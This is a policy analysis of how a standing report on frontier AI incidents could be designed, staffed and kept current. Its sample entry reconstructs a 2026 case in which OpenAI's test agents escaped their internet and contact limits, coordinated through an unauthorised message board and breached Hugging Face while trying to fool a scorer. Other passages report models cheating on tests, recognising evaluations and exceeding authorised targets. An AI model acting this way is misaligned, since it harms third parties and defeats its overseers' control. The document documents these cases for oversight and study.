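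The form's options for causes are also built around machine malfunctions and human mistakes. The reporter can choose "direct cause", which the OECD defines as a malfunction or erroneous output, or a category such as human error or misuse. None of these fits well when an agent works out an effective but forbidden way to finish its task. It would be better to ask, as the American agencies do, whether an operator or attacker instructed the action.

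The form also has smaller problems. It has a field for the date of the first known occurrence but none for the dates of detection and notification, so nobody can use it to calculate a reporting delay. A reporter who ticked Ireland and Kenya as the places where the incident occurred couldn't show which country was the host and which was the victim. The options for breadth of deployment start at "pilot project", so they leave out a model that a developer is still testing. For a hacking agent, "steps to reproduce the incident" could amount to instructions for a crime, so a public report should leave that field out.

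One criterion, whether several AI systems interacted, suits agents very well. Perset and colleagues also expect others to adapt the form. A standing report could keep the 29 criteria so that its entries remain comparable with other databases. It could then add fields for the agent's limits, its tools, the number of agents, whether anyone instructed the action, and the missing dates.

### When does an incident begin, and how many are there?

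Sidhu and colleagues list these as open problems, and the Hugging Face case shows why they matter. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May 2026. They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July. OpenAI took either 54 days or 8 days to notice, depending on which date counts as the start of the incident. The 54-day figure is also debatable, because an internal team had seen some of the activity in late May.

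The end of the incident is no clearer. Sidhu and colleagues' form has a field for when the system returned to normal functioning, but OpenAI never restored this one. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, twelve days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Incident counts can be even more confusing. Anthropic found three hacks when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, or about 2 per 100,000. Suppose OpenAI had launched 50,000 agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The attack would also give a rate of 2 per 100,000 if it were counted as one incident, but 1,400 per 100,000 if each of the roughly 700 agents that took part were counted separately. A journalist could accurately report either rate, making OpenAI look about as safe as Anthropic or hundreds of times worse.

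A workable rule is to start an entry when an agent first affects an outside party and end it when the agent loses access. Earlier breaches inside the company would get their own linked entries. The Hugging Face case would then count as one entry, which would list the number of agents separately. This rule is also synthesis, and other rules could work if applied consistently.

### A sample entry: Hugging Face, July 2026

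The agents had begun to cooperate two months before the attack, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents in a software service they all shared. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. One team saw their activity in late May. Responders investigated an alert on 27 June and traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the message board, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, removed the agents' access and fixed several weaknesses, then restarted its evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents had a new message board and were back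 on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, which seems fair.

METR published a separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, with help from AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but METR says the text notes any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

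Hugging Face had disclosed the attack earlier, on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

In the entry below, "high" confidence means two organisations' records agree or a public document settles the matter. "Medium" means the claim rests mainly on one organisation's records but is detailed or has been partly checked by outsiders. "Low" means the claim is inferred or unchecked. The entry uses evidence up to 30 September 2026.

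| Item | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Control incident and cybersecurity incident: agents under test entered another company's systems without instruction | High |
| Dates | Agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July | High |
| Actors | OpenAI's agents | High: traces in both companies' records match |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some activity by GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium: OpenAI's analysis |
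| Scale | About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack | Medium: METR's estimates, from data that OpenAI supplied |
| Effect on Hugging Face | Agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of code and reached limited internal data | Medium: OpenAI's account, which outside advisers helped to check |
| Other parties | Agents also used an account at an unnamed company and entered a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider | Medium: OpenAI's account; Modal confirmed that its own platform was safe |
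| Detection | Hugging Face found the attack by 16 July. OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July | High for Hugging Face; medium for OpenAI's internal dates |
| Notification | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. It also notified the EU authorities | High for the public announcement; medium for the rest |
| Safeguards switched off | OpenAI had turned off filters against dangerous cyber activity in order to measure the models' full abilities | High: OpenAI admits it |
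| Safeguards that failed | Agents got around the limits on internet access and on contact with one another | High |
| Alarms without enough response | Staff investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but evaluations continued or soon restarted | Medium: OpenAI's account |
| Probable cause: impossible tasks | Agents that couldn't solve their tasks kept looking for ways to cheat | High: OpenAI and METR both found this in the transcripts |
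| Probable cause: training | Earlier training may have rewarded similar cheating | Low: only OpenAI has examined it |
| Disputed | Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | See below |
| Gaps | The exact number of agents launched; an outside check of the earlier warnings and of the training | |

The evidence on impossible tasks is especially good. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but according to OpenAI, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

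METR says only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, and the lack of an exact number is a serious gap. If OpenAI launched 20,000, then 6% of them used the message board, but if it launched 80,000, only 1.5% did. Another developer would want the exact number to estimate how often its own agents might do this.

OpenAI later found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under its normal safeguards, meaning ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Because OpenAI designed the test after the attack and ran it itself, a standing report should include the result with low confidence until an outsider repeats it.

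The main disagreement is about the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026), covering Hugging Face's own investigation, similarly reported that the agents were looking for answers in the company's datasets. METR found that the attack seemed mainly intended to discover how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they got those answers too, so they were trying to learn how to fool it.

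METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for agents that continued the attack when they already had the answers. OpenAI also reports, in its shorter summary, that most of them had the answers, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. The difference still matters for prevention, because moving the answers somewhere safer might have stopped agents that were seeking them but would have done little to stop agents that were trying to study the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't check the agents' methods, and the attack gained them nothing.

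METR's agreement with OpenAI on other points is weaker corroboration than it seems, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and its own report drew partly on METR's findings. METR didn't see that report before publication and didn't try to confirm its claims. METR's investigators also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so they can't settle whether OpenAI should have acted in May or June. The strongest corroboration came from the victim, Hugging Face, which confirmed that during its own response it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI found.

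Each version of an incident entry needs a date and a note of what changed, because an account that was reasonable when written may need revising later. For example, an entry written on 17 July would have attributed the incident to an unknown AI agent. By 22 July, it would have named OpenAI and described the main model as "pre-release". By the end of August, it would have described that model as an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

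### Keeping advice out of the entry

The entry can record that OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after taking the damaged service offline. It shouldn't add that OpenAI was negligent, or that developers must wait a month after such an event. It can include the admission that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, as long as it attributes it to OpenAI.

A report could also usefully record what developers promise to do. OpenAI said it would isolate its test environments better, monitor its agents' reasoning more closely, improve their training and centralise its response to incidents. The next issue could report which of these it had done and whether similar breaches had continued, without judging the plan.

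People who write the report can publish their opinions elsewhere. One of the investigators did this in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence in the same week as METR's report. She called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", and said that she wasn't speaking for her employer or her fellow investigators. Readers who found this alarmist could still use the figure of 700 agents.

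## How quickly would a report on frontier AI go out of date?

A report on frontier AI would start to go out of date on its cut-off date, before anyone had read it. How much this matters depends on how fast each part of its subject changes. People who write country reports and medical reviews have dealt with the same problem for years, though their subjects usually change more slowly.

### Country reports and medical reviews

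The EUAA asks its researchers for information that is "time-relevant, up-to-date and/or the most recent information available". The most recent information isn't always up to date, but a researcher can still use a two-year-old survey of prison conditions, for example, if no newer one exists and she gives the date. Each report states the period it covers and notes that it leaves out later events. The agency aims to update reports "when necessary" rather than at fixed intervals, so it can concentrate on the countries that change most.

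Country researchers can work quickly. The EUAA's *Defining the terms of reference* gives the timetable for a report covering the year to 31 March 2026. Reviewers read the draft between 20 and 27 April, and the authors made their last additions by 30 April, a month after the period ended.

A sudden event can make a report obsolete even if it was produced quickly. While Bashar al-Assad still ruled Syria, the EUAA published a report on the kinds of people his government might target. His fall in December 2024 made much of it obsolete within days, and the EUAA had to issue interim guidance. No AI trend moves that fast, but AI companies release more capable models every few months, whereas most governments don't fall in a typical year.

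In medicine, a systematic review gathers all the research on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and combines the results. In 2007, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues took 100 of these reviews and looked for newer evidence that would have changed their findings. Half the reviews were out of date within 5.5 years. *PROTOCOL: Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews* notes that 7% already showed signs of being out of date on the day they came out.

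Slow publication helps explain that 7%. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found a median of eight months between the last search for evidence and publication. The slowest took almost four years. In fields where researchers publish a lot, a review may stay current for just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*.

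### How fast AI measurements have changed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, much as METR's time horizons do for software tasks. When AISI's first trends report came out in December 2025, the UK government announced that the length of some of these tasks was doubling roughly every eight months. That headline figure was out of date within about two months, because by February 2026 the institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models then exceeded that trend as well, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

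AISI calculated the trend from only a few models, so readers should have expected some revision. But when it left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so a single unusual model doesn't explain the change.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In July the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of about 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software. A buyer who still relied in October on an April report that AI could hardly play these games would have been badly misinformed.

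AI models' time horizons have also grown too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than those in the old set (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. So for more than six months, the best-known chart in the field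 couldn't reliably measure the most capable models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that AI is improving this fast at real work. He argues that tests favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, and that AI companies' own data show much slower progress. He relies mainly on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

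METR's new results partly support Naam. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So a statement that models lack good judgment may stay true for longer than one about how well they write software. But OpenAI's 23% still doubled in seven months, which is very fast by the standards of medicine.

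Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that AI cyber capability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This outside estimate falls between AISI's two figures.

| Measure | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Software tasks, METR's first estimate | Doubling every 7 months since 2019 |
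| Software tasks, METR's November 2026 results | Doubling every 3.6 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI's November 2025 estimate | Doubling every 8 months |
| Cyber tasks, AISI's February 2026 estimate | Doubling every 4.7 months |
| Cyber tasks, Lyptus Research | Doubling every 5.7 months since 2024 |
| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | Success rate doubled in 7 months |
| Medical reviews | Half out of date within 5.5 years |

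The last two rows measure different things from the others. A success rate can't double again once it passes 50%, and a medical review goes out of date when its conclusion changes, even if only slightly.

### How far behind would a report be?

If a quantity doubles every D months, evidence that is m months old understates it by a factor of 2^(m/D). If D is 4, a report that comes out six months after its cut-off date understates it by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A year later, the report's evidence is 18 months old and the factor is 2^4.5, or about 23.

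Suppose the authors found that agents could complete tasks that take a person two hours. By publication, the true figure would be more than five and a half hours. A year after that, it would be 45 hours, more than most people work in a week.

A quarterly report with a one-month lag would be much more current. Its evidence would be one month old on publication and four months old just before the next issue, so it would never be behind by more than a factor of 2. This table shows how far behind a report on each schedule would be just before a new issue.

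| Schedule | Age of evidence | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 1-month lag | 4 months | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Twice a year, 2-month lag | 8 months | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Annual, 2-month lag | 14 months | 11.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Annual, 6-month lag | 18 months | 22.6 | 4.8 | 1.7 |

These factors apply only to the quantity measured. A model that can complete much longer tasks of one kind may not be much better at other kinds of work. METR (2026) notes that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, so an agent that can complete two-hour programming tasks might manage only one- to three-minute tasks of that kind.

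Readers could try to update an old figure themselves, but they would have to choose the right doubling time. Over 18 months, a figure that doubles every 8 months grows about 5-fold, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows 32-fold.

Even specialists misjudge how fast AI capabilities advance. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast on 14 January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she considered this much too conservative, because METR had already estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Report authors should therefore print the date of each measurement and a range of plausible doubling times, and readers should still prefer a newer measurement to their own projection.

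### How often should a new issue come out?

Publishing more often keeps readers better informed but costs more. The following formula is only an illustration of how to balance the two.

Let K be the cost of producing one issue, T the number of months between issues, and L the lag between the cut-off date and publication. Suppose that readers make worse decisions as the evidence ages, and that their combined loss per month is zero on the cut-off date and rises by a fixed amount, a, each month. When the evidence is m months old, readers are losing a × m per month.

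The evidence is L months old when an issue comes out and L + T months old when the next one replaces it. Its average age is therefore L + T/2, and the average monthly cost is:

K/T + aT/2 + aL

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The third doesn't depend on T. The total is lowest when the first two terms are equal, so the best interval is:

T = √(2K/a)

Suppose an issue costs $180,000 to produce and a is $40,000. The best interval is √(360,000/40,000) = √9, or three months.

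| Interval | Production cost per month | Cost of old evidence per month, before lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $180,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| 3 months | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 6 months | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 12 months | $15,000 | $240,000 | $255,000 |

If the subject changed a quarter as fast, a would be $10,000 and the best interval would be six months. The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of a, so a publisher needs to report on AI only twice as often as on a subject that changes a quarter as fast.

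Each month of lag adds $40,000 a month to every row, or $120,000 per quarterly issue. In this example, the publisher could pay for a good deal of extra help with checking if that brought publication forward by a month.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- The cost of old evidence rises by the same amount every month. If capabilities double at regular intervals, this treats every doubling as equally costly. In practice, a hospital might not care about the first two doublings but care very much about the third, if it made an agent capable of breaking into the hospital's records.
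- The subject changes steadily. A new law or a major breach can make a page wrong overnight.
- An issue costs the same to produce however often it comes out. A quarterly issue has fewer new events to cover than an annual one, so it should be somewhat cheaper.
- Authors don't make more mistakes when they work faster.
- Readers switch to the new issue as soon as it appears.

Nobody has measured K or a for a report on frontier AI, so we can't use the formula to prove that three months is right. But under the formula, a moderate mistake in the interval wouldn't raise the total very much. In the example, publishing every six months instead of every three raises the total by 25%, and publishing once a year more than doubles it.

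### Which parts would last?

Some information about frontier AI goes out of date much faster than the rest, as a British warning from December 2026 shows. AISI had tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had strong security, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. Both models broke in on every completed run, although an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any real company.

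Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix weaknesses within hours and keep tested backups. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this advice was new. The precautions were therefore still useful even though the risk estimates had probably gone out of date within about a year.

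Findings about causes can also stay useful after the models that led to them are replaced. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's test tasks more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. For example, the model found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks. Anyone who had read METR's finding would have had good reason to watch for cheating, even in a different model.

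How often models misbehave can change much faster. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A report that gave the 48% figure would have needed a correction by September, but people could still have used its explanation of why agents cheat to decide what to test for in the next model.

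Definitions last longer still. The distinction between a near miss and an incident doesn't depend on which model is most capable. Laws change more often than definitions, but usually on dates an editor can plan for. For example, the date the New York and Illinois laws would take effect, 1 January 2027, was known months in advance.

### A schedule in three layers

The interval formula can apply to each part of a report separately. Suppose the harm to readers from outdated definitions and legal summaries grows one sixteenth as fast as the harm from outdated capability scores, and that both take as much work to update. The best interval for definitions and legal summaries is then four times as long. Capability scores might need an update every three months, for example, and definitions every twelve. This suggests the following schedule, which is a synthesis rather than a published proposal.

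| Layer | Contents | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Core report | Definitions, methods, laws, institutions, well-established causes | Once a year |
| Update | Incidents, exposure, safeguards, capability scores | Every three months, one month after the cut-off date |
| Notice | A single event, correction or surprising measurement | Within about a week |

Notices would deal with sudden changes, which the formula ignores. Each one should name the passages it replaces, because otherwise a reader could quote the old page without knowing that anything had changed. The editors would also need strict conditions for issuing them, or they would soon be sending one for every product launch. They might issue a notice only when:

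- an agent causes a kind of harm that the report hasn't covered;
- a new measurement falls outside the range in the last issue;
- someone shows that an important statement was wrong; or
- a law changes unexpectedly.

Had this system been in place in 2026, an update with a cut-off date of 30 June would have come out at the end of July and left out the attack on Hugging Face, which was widely discussed by then. A notice on 22 July could have reported that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and another at the end of August could have summarised the investigations. The update at the end of October would have included a full entry on the attack. It would also have added the Medicare breach, which became public only in September, to the figures for April to June. A notice in early December could have reported the Zero Energy result.

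The annual core report would let the editors check the quarterly updates as a whole. They could merge duplicate entries, revise old totals, and see whether a cause they had called "probable" in March still looked probable in December.

### What living reviews can teach

Medical researchers have developed a similar approach called a "living systematic review", in which they keep searching for new studies and revise the review when they find something important. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization used a living review of drug trials for its treatment guidelines. It advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients in November 2020, then recommended the drug for some patients in 2022 after more trials had reported. With a traditional review, doctors might have waited years for the change.

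Living reviews are a lot of work. Researchers who updated a three-year-old review of nerve pain in animals had to screen 11,000 new publications, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. A report on frontier AI would have far fewer incidents to check, but many would need phone calls to companies and victims.

Publishers also find it hard to keep to a schedule. Cochrane, an international network that produces medical reviews, recommended updating them within two years, but only 153 of the 501 Cochrane reviews in *The global stock of research evidence relevant to health systems policymaking* met this standard. Promising quarterly updates and missing two may do more damage than promising two a year, because readers will assume that nothing happened in the quarters without an update. Printing the date on which someone last checked each section would help.

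Many of the updates that Cochrane did publish made little difference. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined 204 updated reviews that combined results from several trials, and found that only 8 had changed their conclusions and 111 had no new trials in their main analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* warns that updating reviews too often can waste resources.

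It may therefore be better to check often and rewrite only when necessary. In *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues (2013) tried this with 24 reviews. They used limited searches for new studies, among other methods, to decide which reviews needed an update. Editors of an AI report could do the same with the core by spending a day each quarter checking whether any definition or explanation had become wrong.

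A new drug trial usually adds evidence about a drug that hasn't changed, so the old conclusion often survives. The comparison is limited because a new AI model is a different product. Only 8 of 204 reviews changed their conclusions, which is a reason to leave the explanations of past incidents alone for a while, but not to keep last year's capability scores.

### Problems that faster publication wouldn't solve

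A faster reporting schedule doesn't help if nobody has a suitable test. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. TRT Haber reports that AISI had planned to keep using the test for several months.

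A test that has become too easy can make an old figure look current. If a model scores 98% and its much better successor scores 99%, a reader may think that progress has almost stopped. Time horizons have a related problem, because METR can't find a model's limit without tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR could say only that its time horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Once models score close to the maximum on a test, editors should stop using it to show a trend and should say that it can no longer distinguish between them.

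The way people run a test can also affect a model's score as much as several months of progress. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are useful, but a chart that compared another model's standard score with Astra's 99.9% would be misleading, even if the data were recent.

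Models can become unavailable before outsiders study them. OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, and it never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and its summer list of recent models without a measurement included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Unlike a country researcher, who can usually interview people about what happened last year, an AI researcher can't rerun a test on a withdrawn model unless the developer has kept it and gives her access. A report could list these models so that readers know which results nobody outside the company has checked.

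A model can also change without getting a new name. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed both simulated attacks on company networks. If a report gave only the model's name, readers could not tell which version a score belonged to.

New kinds of event are harder to plan for. Asylum researchers have long studied arrests, torture and forced recruitment, so they can include questions about them in their terms of reference. In early 2026, few people would have thought to ask whether agents in separate tests were leaving one another messages. AISI said that the models in the Zero Energy test carried out original security research on their own, something AISI hadn't seen before. A fixed list of questions would miss such behaviour, so each update should include a short section on anything that doesn't fit the existing categories.

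A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is perhaps the hardest problem. Governments can also clean up a prison before inspectors arrive, but researchers reporting on a country can ask former prisoners what it was like the rest of the time. For an unreleased model, tests may be almost the only evidence. The blogger Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI itself judged that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

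This makes GPT-6 Astra's 0% rate of going beyond its authorised target harder to interpret. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the model may have realised it was being tested. A newer test of the same kind wouldn't show which. Logs of the model's ordinary work would be better evidence, so a report should put any figures from real use beside the test result, and give the result low confidence when there are none.

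## Who should write the report, and how could it stay independent?

Developers own the logs that would show how their models behave in ordinary use, so whoever writes a standing report needs access to them. The authors also need technical skill, the freedom to report unwelcome findings, and enough staff to publish each update soon after its cut-off date. Ideally, officials in both Washington and Beijing would accept the report.

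Six kinds of organisation could do the work. The ratings below are judgments, and the rest of this section gives the evidence for them.

| Candidate | Access to confidential evidence | Technical skill | Independence | Speed | Acceptance by rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Good, while developers cooperate | High | Weak against its own government | Fast | Low |
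| International scientific panel | Little | High, but mostly in reviewing research | Fairly good | Slow | Highest |
| OECD | Little | Good on definitions and data | Fairly good, though governments run it | Medium | Limited: China isn't a member |
| Non-profit database | Almost none | Varies | Strong against governments, but it needs donors | Fast | Medium |
| Industry body | Best | High | Weak against developers | Fast if members agree | Low |
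| Network of national institutes | As good as its members' | High | Better than one institute's | Medium | Low |

Several governments set up the network in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The industry body would be the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have most of the evidence and many of the people who understand it. However, few readers would trust an account of the Hugging Face breach from an organisation that OpenAI helps to fund, so the Forum would be more useful supplying information than writing the report.

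### Why developers keep the evidence to themselves

McGregor thinks companies stay silent because they fear lawsuits. That fear has a legal basis in discovery, the process that lets each side in an American lawsuit demand relevant documents from the other. If an engineer writes a frank account of why a chatbot gave dangerous advice, a jury may later read it. The companies that best understand a failure therefore risk the most by documenting it.

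Many companies collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues" instead of incident records, such as bug reports, user complaints and notes on model flaws. These give whoever writes a common report something practical to ask for. A company that says it has no file of incidents may still have 3,000 complaints about its booking agent.

Companies also have commercial motives for silence. A rival would learn from figures on agent hours how fast a product was growing, and customers might leave if they heard that a safeguard had failed. A safe harbour would weaken the legal motive but not the commercial ones.

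Governments could collect the evidence themselves, as they do for plane crashes and the side effects of drugs. McGregor thinks they hesitate because information about harm increases the liability of powerful companies, which makes collecting it politically difficult. The American agency that collects data on dangerous consumer products had to fight for that power, and opponents still contest it. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in June 2026, would define the main terms for AI incidents and could lead to federal reporting, but it lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

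Outsiders mostly see what developers choose to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for months with direct access to its systems, and who could therefore choose what to look at. Suppose the company has logs of 100,000 agent runs, and agents breached their limits in 200 of them. An evaluator who reads 1,000 runs at random has about an 86% chance of finding at least one breach. If the company picks the 1,000 runs instead, the chance could be zero.

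She would still depend on the company for office space and access to its systems, and after a year she might also have friends there. Her contract should therefore let her choose her own samples and publish without the company's approval, apart from narrow deletions that she marks in the text. Paying her from a common fund would also help.

A power to compel evidence would let investigators get it from companies that refuse to cooperate. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can demand records from an airline but can't fine it. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, although officials have to keep much of what they receive confidential. But such powers generally stop at the border, so an American order might not get logs from a Chinese developer. They also strengthen the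 motive McGregor describes, because a company that expects to hand over its internal reports may write fewer of them. Investigators can demand only records that exist, so they would also need rules requiring companies to keep logs.

### When the author works for a government

The American institute has good access to companies' models. By May 2026, it had agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The institute is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

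In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and gives the institute's parent, NIST, a consulting role.

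In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI.

On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. CAISSI had no permanent director. The White House had dismissed one within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

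The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it pointed to the new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that President Trump had commissioned from his science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people."

Neither news report shows that anyone changed a finding. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could even bring CAISSI more money and attention. The halt to publication is more worrying. A pause of a few weeks might have been reasonable while officials worked out the new order, but five months later the public still couldn't see the results. When the State Department shortened its human rights reports, readers could at least compare the new editions with the old ones.

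Several rules would make this kind of pressure harder to apply, or at least easier to notice:

- The report has fixed publication dates, so that everyone can see when an issue is missing.
- More than one government funds it, and they commit the money several years ahead.
- Its editor has a fixed term, and funders must publish their reasons for any dismissal.
- Governments and companies may comment on drafts but can't veto a sentence, and the authors publish their replies.

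These rules would do little to protect authors whom a president or minister can move to another office. The authors should therefore work outside government, even if national institutes supply some of their evidence.

### What the accord's auditors could add

Under the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company is supposed to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board that receives the findings.

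At a White House meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

These auditors may get access that no journalist or academic has. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the government won't appoint a common auditor and that the accord doesn't specify a single method. One auditor might spend six months reading agents' logs while another spends two weeks reading policy documents. Both could tell a board that its controls were working, but a standing report couldn't meaningfully compare their findings.

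The bigger limitation is that the auditors report to the boards. A board that learns the company's monitoring missed 40 breaches can have the problem fixed without telling anyone else. The accord would help a common report much more if every auditor published answers to the same few questions. For example, each could state how many agent runs it sampled, how many breaches it found, and how many of those the company already knew about.

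### Would Washington and Beijing accept the same report?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) comes closest to an account that rival states share. Its backers included the UK, China and the EU. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a newsletter post based on TIME's reporting. American officials commented on drafts, and it is unclear why the United States declined.

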